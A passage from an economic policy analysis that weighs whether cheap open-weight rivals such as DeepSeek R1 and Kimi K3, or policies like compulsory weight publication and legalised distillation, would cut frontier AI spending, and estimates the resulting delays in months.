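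The results for established companies conflict. Garmaise (2011), in *Ties that Truly Bind*, found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced research spending and capital spending per employee, and suggested that managers who could not leave had less reason to improve their skills. But Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, while fewer people started companies. Jeffers measured capital investment rather than research, and the two studies covered different companies and legal changes, so both could be right.

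A company that loses a researcher to a competitor may hire another who brings new knowledge, and both companies may then do better research. That helps to explain how frontier AI grew up largely in California, where investors gave developers tens of billions of dollars even though the state doesn't enforce most non-competes. Making it easier for employees to leave might therefore reduce frontier spending less than making it easier to copy a finished model, because the leading developers would get some of each other's knowledge in return.

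### Losing past profits and expecting future losses

The licences for German and Bell patents covered existing inventions. The owners had already paid for that research, so the licences could affect their later budgets only by reducing their income or making them expect to lose control of future inventions too. A rule covering every future invention would reduce expected profit much more.

Suppose a company expects a $100 million profit from its next invention and would lose $40 million of that if the government forced it to license the invention. If the government has forced a licence once and the company sees a one in ten chance of another, its expected profit falls to $96 million. With the drug-research elasticity of 0.58, the company would spend about 2 per cent less on research. If the law required a licence every time, the expected profit would be $60 million and spending would fall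 by about 26 per cent. A study of a single forced licence could therefore find no harm to the original innovator even if a permanent rule with the same terms would do a lot of harm.

A permanent rule would also apply to the company's competitors, so each company would lose some profit but gain access to the others' work, which could speed up progress, as in Bessen and Maskin's model. If frontier developers shared methods, they could avoid repeating each other's experiments and spend the savings on larger training runs. Sharing finished models would help the leaders less, because they already have their own, and it would give their customers a free substitute. We therefore can't infer from the large gains in follow-on innovation after the Bell settlement and the cancelled patents whether the best available AI model would improve faster.

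## AI investment after cheap rivals appeared in 2025 and 2026

Two Chinese releases give more direct evidence about AI than evidence from drugs or patents does. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones, and anyone could download them. If cheap imitation discourages investment in frontier AI, spending should have fallen or grown more slowly afterwards.

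### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Taboga, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model, on maths and science tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, at $15 and $60. Other companies could host R1, so its price could not stay far above the cost of renting chips.

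Investors cared most about how little R1 seemed to have cost. DeepSeek said the compute cost about $5.6 million for training the underlying model and about $294,000 for the later stage that taught it to reason. The first figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims.

Share prices fell only after users and analysts had spent several days with R1. On Monday 27 January Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, or almost $600 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Investors had been counting on AI developers to buy ever more chips, and after R1 it seemed that developers might need far fewer.

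OpenAI responded within days. It cut its prices twice and released another reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). OpenAI can't have built o3-mini in the eleven days after R1 came out, so R1 may have led OpenAI to release it sooner, but did not prompt the research behind it.

The companies that buy the most AI chips did not cut their plans. TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025) reported on 7 February that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still intended to spend $325 billion on capital projects in 2025. Amazon alone planned $100 billion, up from about $83 billion the year before, according to the technology writer Siegler. The four companies eventually spent $416 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally by the analyst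 Charles Fitzgerald. Part of the $91 billion difference probably reflects how the spending was counted, because the tally includes finance leases (long rentals that companies account for much like purchases) and some of the original plans may have left them out.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3*.

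K3 was much less of a bargain than R1. Its token prices were three to four times those of Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, and matched those of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5. The average task in the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.94 on K3 and $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The average was $0.04 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Reactions to K3 therefore mainly show how investors and developers respond to another strong competitor, rather than to a very cheap one like R1.

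Taboga compared share prices over the few days in which markets reacted to each release.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |
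| Futures tied to OpenAI's value | not available | −5.0% |
| Futures tied to Anthropic's value | not available | −1.8% |

The American market fell by about the same amount after R1 and K3, but investors sold different companies. After K3, shares fell the most at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sell models close to the frontier and little else. Alibaba develops strong models too, but it also has a cloud business and an online marketplace, and its shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that investors saw R1 as news about how many chips AI needs, and K3 as news that developers had one more serious competitor.

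Other events could have exaggerated K3's effect on the July figures or hidden part of it. Chip shares had been falling for weeks because investors thought they had become too expensive, as Choe (2026) reported in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*. South Korea's market, which depends on two memory-chip makers, had already fallen 6.4 per cent on one day that week and 8.9 per cent on another, and it was closed on 17 July. The war with Iran was also pushing up oil prices.

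### Capital spending before and after K3

The four large technology companies forecast their annual capital spending and revise the forecast every quarter. K3 came out between the April and July forecasts. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the January to October 2026 editions of Fitzgerald's tally.

| | Spent in 2025 | January forecast for 2026 | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
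| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | over 140 | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 416.4 | over 640 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Alphabet raised its forecast on 22 July, six days after K3's launch, and none of the four companies cut its real spending plans that month. But the July increase is weak evidence of their confidence. Amazon attributed its extra $20 billion to more expensive memory chips, and Microsoft's $15 billion reduction came from a change in how it accounts for leases, as Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) explains. Without those two changes, the total would have risen by only 2 to 3 per cent, mostly because Alphabet was receiving new capacity sooner than expected. Microsoft cut its forecast again in October after outside suppliers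 delivered late, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

Over a longer period, spending growth sped up. The four companies spent $155 billion in 2023 and about $250 billion in 2024, a 61 per cent increase. Their spending rose by 67 per cent in 2025, the year R1 was released, and the October forecasts imply a rise of 73 to 78 per cent in 2026. Higher memory prices at Amazon account for about five percentage points of the 2026 rise.

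The companies will find it harder to keep up this spending without outside money. In the year to September 2026, they had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow is growing by about 23 per cent a year and their capital spending by about 70 per cent. In July UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* warned of a growing risk that spending in 2028 would be lower than in 2027.

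So far these companies have paid for most of their AI spending out of profits from other businesses. As they borrow more or sell shares, their budgets will depend more on what investors expect AI to earn. Investors are already watching closely. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent, losing about $500 billion in market value, after its search business grew more slowly than expected (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet still expects to increase capital spending significantly in 2027.

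### Customers, prices and valuations

Closed developers lost a large share of usage, but not straight after R1. In the week R1 came out, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, by Taboga's estimate, and a year later they still handled 62 per cent. By the week of 20 July 2026 their share was 23 per cent. K3 had been on sale for only a few days by then, so most of the fall must have come from earlier and cheaper models.

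The four developers' traffic kept growing, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Other developers' traffic rose from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion in the last six months. Some of that growth probably came from work that nobody would have bought at closed models' prices, but some replaced closed models. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

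The price of the best models has fallen little. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview when R1 appeared, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 when K3 appeared. Anthropic charged $15 for its mid-range Sonnet model on both dates. Customers got much better models for their money, but developers with a new lead could still charge high prices.

The clearest sign of pressure on prices after K3 is in Anthropic's accounts, where price cuts and discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about 3 per cent. Competition from OpenAI may explain as much of that drop as K3 does. Serving customers costs Anthropic only a small share of its revenue, so its margin still had a lot of room to fall.

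Investors kept paying more for the leading developers. They valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, before R1, and at $852 billion in March 2026. Anthropic went public four months after K3 at about $1.5 trillion. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic. Investors seem to have thought that both open-weight and closed developers could grow enormously.

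### Who opened and who closed

Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models but kept those of its new Muse models private in 2026. By October it was telling investors that Muse was expensive to run but would become more than ten times as efficient within a year, and profitable once sales grew. Meta also raised the lower end of its capital-spending forecast three times that year. A company spending that much has a stronger reason to charge for the results, so the change is consistent with the idea that the ability to capture returns matters, but it doesn't show that Meta would have spent less if it had kept publishing weights.

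Several American companies now publish some models and keep their best ones private. OpenAI published gpt-oss, and Google published its small Gemma models. Nvidia published its Nemotron models and, for some of them, the training data too.

Chinese developers became more open. Days after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, although it had usually kept its largest models private. According to Interconnects, Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in the week of the launch. American developers therefore have to plan for more strong open-weight competitors, whatever Meta does.

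### Dean Ball's argument

The day after K3's launch, Dean Ball wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, earlier helped write the Trump administration's plan for AI. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes how he defended the claim when challenged.

Ball thinks open-weight models spread existing capability about as fast as closed models do, but slow improvement in the most capable models. A developer spends billions of dollars on a model, and within months a free model does nearly the same work. Prices then fall, leaving the developer with less profit and less investor money for the next model. If this continued, only governments would pay for frontier models, an outcome Ball called "full AI communism", according to Scientific American.

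Ball's employer, OpenAI, competes with open-weight models and would gain if regulators restricted them. Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But OpenAI also had a reason to play down the threat. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* points out that their value depends on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. Telling investors that free models destroy the returns would make those shares harder to sell.

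The first part of the argument, that prices fall, has some support. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests and leave 5 per cent for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even then, if a frontier model costs ten times as much per request, the closed developers would receive about a third of the revenue. Ball's final stage, in which only governments pay, would require the price premium for the best models to disappear almost completely, and neither R1 nor K3 came close to causing that.

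Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, agrees with Ball about the direction of the effect. Lambert expects thinner margins and harder fundraising to delay the most powerful AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Lambert welcomes the delay, and as a builder of open models has an interest in their reputation. This makes the agreement with Ball on the economics more persuasive, because opponents of open models use the same point against them.

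Ball assumes that advancing the frontier costs roughly what American companies now spend. Lambert notes that Chinese developers have raised far less money than American ones, yet K3 was third on Lambert's ranking of companies by their best model. If Moonshot could advance the frontier for much less, Ball's conclusion would be weaker, because a fall in OpenAI's profits would matter less to the pace of AI. However, catching up is cheaper than leading, and Lambert expects American companies to stay ahead because they can raise more money.

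### Replies to Ball

Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that Ball's claim holds only for the speed of model development. Chilson also counts it as acceleration when cheap models let public agencies, smaller companies and poorer countries use AI to solve problems. Krish Ray, a software developer, made a similar point. Ball accepted that open models help adoption in the short term, so this reply does not weaken the claim about the frontier.

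The venture capitalist Tunguz disputes that claim, arguing that competition makes the whole market move faster. Tunguz's evidence is that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models, Moonshot has developed a new design, and the industry is working harder to catch up with Fable 5. Venture capitalists gain from cheap models, because the start-ups they invest in often have to buy them. Tunguz's examples show that developers respond to competitors, but not that open weights speed up frontier development. Fable 5 is a closed model, and competition between closed developers could create the same pressure without giving customers a free substitute.

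Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares open-weight models with the free software of the 1990s. Free web-server programs made it cheaper to build websites, and as the internet grew, so did demand for paid databases and cloud services. Something similar may be happening in AI. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, although R1 had made investors fear that developers would need fewer chips. But Nvidia also earns money when companies run cheap models, so its sales could keep growing even if developers spent a smaller share of their budgets on frontier research.

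*Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball on the blog continuouswritting, compares model weights with programming languages. Google, Microsoft and Meta all developed languages that anyone can use, and none had trouble raising money, because the tools and services around a language are worth more than the language. The comparison helps explain why customers might stay with Claude Code after a free model catches up. But a programming language costs far less to develop than a frontier model, and its owner doesn't have to replace it every few months to keep customers.

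Shortages of computing capacity may have protected spending more than any of this. Amazon said in July 2026 that it could not meet all its customers' demand that year and probably wouldn't in 2027 either. Microsoft was still short of capacity in October. If companies want 130 units and suppliers can deliver only 100, lower expected returns could cut demand by a fifth, to 104, and suppliers would still sell everything they can build. A fall in returns could then lower the price of capacity or change who gets it long before total construction slowed. This protection would end when supply caught up.

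### How much the two episodes can show

The two episodes are good evidence that one strong, cheap rival is not enough to make AI investment collapse suddenly. After R1, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any US company up to that point, but the companies that buy its chips then increased their spending faster than before.

A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If cheap rivals reduced the four companies' 2026 spending by 15 per cent, the total would have been about $860 billion without them, double the 2025 figure instead of about 75 per cent higher. That would be faster growth than in any recent year, but it is conceivable, because Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025 and cloud companies could not meet demand.

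Contracts also delay any response to cheap rivals. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of goods and services, more than four times its forecast capital spending for the year, though the total also covers energy and inventory for resale. Anthropic's commitments are similar in size. K3 could change only spending that companies had not yet committed to, and by early December it had been out for less than five months.

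Capital spending is also a poor measure of frontier research. Meta said in January 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, according to Platformonomics (2025). Cloud companies rent their data centres to businesses that run open models. If an American company switched from Claude to K3 and ran K3 on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic would lose revenue while Microsoft would need just as many chips. Capital spending can therefore stay high even if developers spend less on training the best models.

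There is also no unaffected group for comparison, because every developer faced R1 and K3 at the same time. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) comes closest to providing one by comparing 23 open-weight releases with 24 closed ones between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Shares in American technology companies tied to AI may also have done worse around open releases, as Ball's argument would predict, but the data are too noisy to be sure. Björkegren suggests several explanations for the bond yields, including that open models lead companies to borrow more to invest, which would be the opposite of a slowdown.

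Better evidence would separate frontier research from other spending. Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders may be able to compare its research compute with its revenue. If research compute fell relative to revenue after a strong open release, that would suggest competition had reduced research investment, especially if Google, which depends less on selling models, did not also cut back. If prices for renting large clusters of chips fell while demand for running models kept rising, developers would probably be training less.

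Economists could also compare different uses of AI. A frontier model loses half its share of programming work on OpenRouter in nine weeks but keeps its share of translation work for at least a year. If weak returns discourage research, developers should gradually move researchers and compute from uses like programming to uses like translation. So far they seem to have done the reverse and competed hardest over programming. But programming is by far the largest use on OpenRouter, and a large market can justify heavy spending even when each lead is short.

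Zhipu and MiniMax may provide the earliest test of Ball's claim about investors. Zhipu's market value fell by 35 per cent and MiniMax's by 17 per cent within two days, which makes it more expensive for them to raise money by selling shares. If they now train smaller models than comparable developers with other businesses, such as Alibaba and Tencent, lower expected returns will have reduced their research. Neither company leads the frontier, so even a clear result would be better evidence about the followers than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

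## How much slower AI would advance if spending fell

A developer that loses 30 per cent of its research budget keeps what it has already learned and continues to improve its models, but more slowly. One way to measure the slowdown is by how many months later the developer would reach a given capability.

### What the money buys

Most research spending goes on compute and staff. Part of the compute trains the models that customers use. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Researchers use much of the remaining compute for experiments to find out which designs, data and training methods work before trying them on a large model. Developers also pay for data, including text that other models generate.

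An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used models that write computer programs to illustrate how quickly the gains from larger training runs shrink. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that worked from about 65 per cent to 75 per cent, and a $1 billion budget would have raised it to only about 80 per cent. Users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to apply existing models.

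Better methods can therefore do the same job as more compute, and researchers combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. If new methods let the developer match last year's model with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Developers also attribute most of the progress to methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability.

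Some of what counts as algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and published designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is far below sixfold a year, probably because the experiment covered only pretraining, public methods and small models. Patel and Han add that new designs mattered mostly because they made much larger training runs possible, so compute and efficiency are not fully separate.

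### Most research compute goes on experiments

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A chip that does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would take about 56 million hours to do 10^26 operations, which would cost about $110 million. Ten such runs would cost $1.1 billion, but Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute that did not serve customers. Most of that money must have gone to work other than these training runs. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI also used only a minority of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs of released models.

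According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Anthropic's figures show how much models can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text, but their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 12 points lower.

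A developer with less money could keep its largest training run at full size and still fall behind, because it would run fewer experiments and do less reinforcement learning.

### The delay if efficiency keeps improving

The simplest calculation assumes that a cut reduces compute and leaves efficiency alone. Suppose compute grows threefold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 18-fold. A one-off cut of 30 per cent leaves the developer with 0.7 times the effective compute it would have had. The delay is the time that normal growth takes to make up the difference:

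delay = ln(1/0.7) / ln(18) = 0.357 / 2.89 = 0.12 years, or about 1.5 months

For comparison, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Other current figures for compute growth hardly change the result. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, which gives a delay of 1.3 months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), which gives 1.6 months. The efficiency figure matters more, since the delay would be 2.5 months if efficiency grew only 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment.

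A lasting fall in compute growth sets a developer back more than a one-off cut. If compute grew twofold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year instead of 18-fold, about 14 per cent slower in log terms. The developer would be 1.7 months behind after one year and five months behind after three.

### When experiments produce the efficiency gains

This calculation is too optimistic, because efficiency improves only when researchers test new ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

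(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute falls by 30 per cent and staff numbers stay the same, software progress slows by about 15 per cent, since 0.7^0.45 is 0.85. Over a year, this adds about 1.1 months to the original 1.5-month delay, for a total of 2.6 months.

Cutting staff by 30 per cent as well would lengthen the delay, but it should still be no more than 3.9 months. If compute and research labour both grow threefold a year, a developer that loses 30 per cent of both gets back to its old level in ln(1/0.7) / ln(3) years, or 3.9 months. From then on it has the same resources it would have had without the cut, 3.9 months late. The delay to its models would probably be a little shorter, because it keeps what it learned before the cut.

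The same reasoning applies to slower growth. If a developer's resources double each year instead of tripling, they grow eightfold in three years instead of 27-fold. At the old rate they would have grown eightfold in 1.9 years, so the developer could be up to 13 months behind, compared with five months if efficiency were unaffected.

Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its 2026 model with three times as much compute as its 2025 model, and its new methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at that scale. At the 2025 scale, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. A company that stopped scaling up would therefore miss out on some efficiency gains as well as the extra compute. Davidson thinks this effect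 is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do.

An estimate from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is a rough check on these methods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research that improves capability to 15 per cent of a developer's compute from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in progress once AI does the research, by about a year. In their illustrative example, the developer would otherwise use 64 per cent, so the limit is a 77 per cent cut. The two methods above give delays of 6 and 16 months for a cut of that size.

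### AI systems that do research

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up is only about 1.4 times when the data include other developers' models.

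Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the speed-up to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and the extra compute would also have sped up progress. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. If Tadepalli is right, a spending cut would slow progress more than METR's figure implies, because more of the recent progress depended on compute the company had to buy.

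In the simplest calculation, a 30 per cent cut in compute would delay progress by about three weeks instead of six if effective compute grew twice as fast in log terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems that do algorithmic research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That would make progress depend less on the budget for any single run.

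But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a developer with more compute can run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. In Tadepalli's equation, a 30 per cent cut in compute slows software progress by 15 per cent if people do all the research, and by 30 per cent if AI does it all, because the cut then also reduces research labour. Automation therefore makes the pace of research depend more on the compute budget and less on the salary budget.

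Cheaper AI labour would partly offset the effect of lower spending. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total AI compute grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a developer that lost 30 per cent of its agents and of its compute for experiments would regain the agents in about three months and the compute in four and a half. Experiments would probably become the main constraint. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR did not observe any clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence on this from the public report.

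### Where the cut falls

Developers repeat a lot of each other's research, so sharing methods could make up for part of a cut in spending. Suppose a developer runs 100 experiments and 25 of them repeat work a competitor has already done, so it learns 75 new things. If its budget falls by 30 per cent but competitors publish their methods, it can run 70 experiments without repeating any, and it learns about 7 per cent less. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot publish many of their methods, so the companies that lower the leaders' returns also save them some research. The leading American companies publish much less, which limits the saving.

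Shortages of chips and power would also shorten the delay. If lower chip prices absorbed half of an industry-wide 30 per cent spending cut, developers would lose only about 15 per cent of their compute, and the delay would be less than half as long. If only one developer cut back, others could rent the chips it gave up. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so until recently they could increase their compute faster than the supply of chips grew by taking a larger share. As that share rises, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, and some of their planned spending would have raised prices without buying more compute.

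A developer can also protect capability research by cutting other uses of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among improving its models, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 per cent of compute sits idle and 19 per cent serves customers. A developer could use the idle compute first, but turning customers away would lose revenue when it most needs the money.

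If cheap rivals forced Anthropic to lower its prices but it kept serving the same customers, any cut in compute would fall entirely on the roughly three quarters that it doesn't use to serve them. A 30 per cent cut in total compute would then reduce research compute by about 41 per cent. The delay would be 2.2 months by the simplest calculation, and up to 5.8 months if Anthropic reduced its research staff in proportion.

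### How long the delay would be

The table gives the delay, in months, for one-off cuts of different sizes, assuming that compute and research labour grow threefold a year before and after the cut, efficiency normally grows sixfold, and the cut falls evenly on customers and research.

| Cut in spending | Efficiency gains continue as before | Less compute for experiments, same staff (after one year) | Less compute and fewer staff (upper limit) |
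|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Evidence from drug research suggests that a 30 per cent fall in returns would reduce spending by about 20 per cent, though the cut could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would delay the frontier by about one to two and a half months, and cuts across the full range would delay it by about two weeks to nearly six months. In late 2025 the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a four-month delay would set the frontier back about 0.18 units, nearly as much as the roughly 0.2 units that then separated the best model from the tenth best.

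These figures depend most on the assumption that spending returns to threefold annual growth. If investors lost confidence and growth stayed at twofold, the delay would reach 5 to 13 months after three years and keep getting longer. Growth may slow even without cheap rivals. Anthropic's contracts for the year to September 2027 come to less than twice its current annual spending on compute, although it can buy more at short notice. A developer whose resources grow more slowly takes longer to make up for any cut, so with twofold growth the upper limit of the delay from a 30 per cent cut rises from 3.9 months to 6.2.

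## Policies that would reduce developers' returns, and what each would do

A government could try to slow AI development by reducing developers' profits, whether by weakening a legal protection, taxing the profits or breaking up the companies. Any of these would slow frontier development only by shrinking research budgets. If compute and research labour would otherwise grow threefold a year, the drug-research elasticity of 0.58 can be used to estimate roughly how long each measure would delay development.

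### Publishing or licensing weights

Under a duty to publish weights, a developer could no longer keep its model private while selling the model's answers. The developer's loss depends mostly on when the duty takes effect. The table assumes that a developer would normally sell a model for 16 months while its profit shrinks at a net rate of 0.85 a year, as in the OpenRouter example, and that free copies eliminate all profit from the day of publication.

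| Exclusive sales before publication | Fall in the model's value | Fall in research spending | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16% | 9% | 0.4 to 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 49% | 32% | 1.6 to 4.3 months |
| 4 months | 64% | 44% | 2.4 to 6.4 months |

These figures are probably too high, because developers could still charge for hosting their models, as Alibaba does. The loss would also be smaller if the market grew more slowly. At the rate Anthropic's revenue has been growing, a six-month rule would cut a model's value by 34 per cent instead of 49.

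Developers would also change their prices. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a legal duty of full openness makes a competitor's model so easy to adopt that a developer with a low introductory fee gives up on keeping its customer and raises the fee. The customer may then do less with the model, even though it is easier to adapt. The paper calls this an openness trap, which can disappear when customers can carry most of their experience to another model.

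An American rule requiring companies to release the weights of models they sell would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a Chinese developer could download those weights without having to share anything in return. The American companies could also sell only their weaker models and keep the best for their own use. A government could extend the rule to unsold models, but it would need to know what each company had trained.

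Compulsory licensing would cost developers less, because they would collect royalties. But a permanent requirement to license weights would be much harsher than the one-off licences that the German chemical firms and the Bell System had to grant.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a milder rule, under which developers would publish a small version of each frontier model after a delay so that outside researchers could study how such models behave. The paper argues that findings from small models carry over reliably to large ones. Because the released model would be capped at a small fraction of the original's size, it would take few customers from the original, and the rule would barely affect frontier development.

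### Legal permission to distil

Developers' terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models, and a legislature could make those clauses unenforceable. Little else in American law protects the answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, rules out copyright and patents, and thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail because any customer can see the same kind of answers. Computer-fraud law might cover anyone who uses false identities to keep collecting answers after a developer has cut them off. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking the terms of service alone generally doesn't violate that law.

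The trade-secret argument may have become stronger since July 2026, when Sokhansanj thought the case would be different if distillers could obtain reasoning that a model hides from customers, but saw no evidence that they could. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract its models' reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

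Permission to train on frontier models' outputs would matter most to American companies, since Chinese developers allegedly ignore the contracts already. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, points out that an American company may train on a Chinese open model that learned from Claude, but not on Claude itself. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early step of fine-tuning its own model. Sequoia proposes that frontier developers sell training rights to verified Western companies, covering capabilities some way behind the frontier. If no such market develops, the government could make sales a condition of large federal contracts. Start-ups that Sequoia might invest in would benefit, but its description of the current route through Chinese models is accurate.

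Nobody has measured how much faster competitors would catch up if distillation were legal. Suppose legalisation raised the rate at which a model loses market share from 3.2 to 3.5 log points a year. The model's value would fall by 15 per cent, research spending would fall by about 9 per cent, and the frontier would arrive between 0.4 and 1 month later. Developers could also limit the damage. Anthropic said its October defences, such as blocking accounts and stopping users from editing a conversation's history, had cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. Unless the law also required developers to serve their competitors, legalising distillation would mostly move some profit to smaller American companies.

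### Trade secrets, non-competes and ownership of outputs

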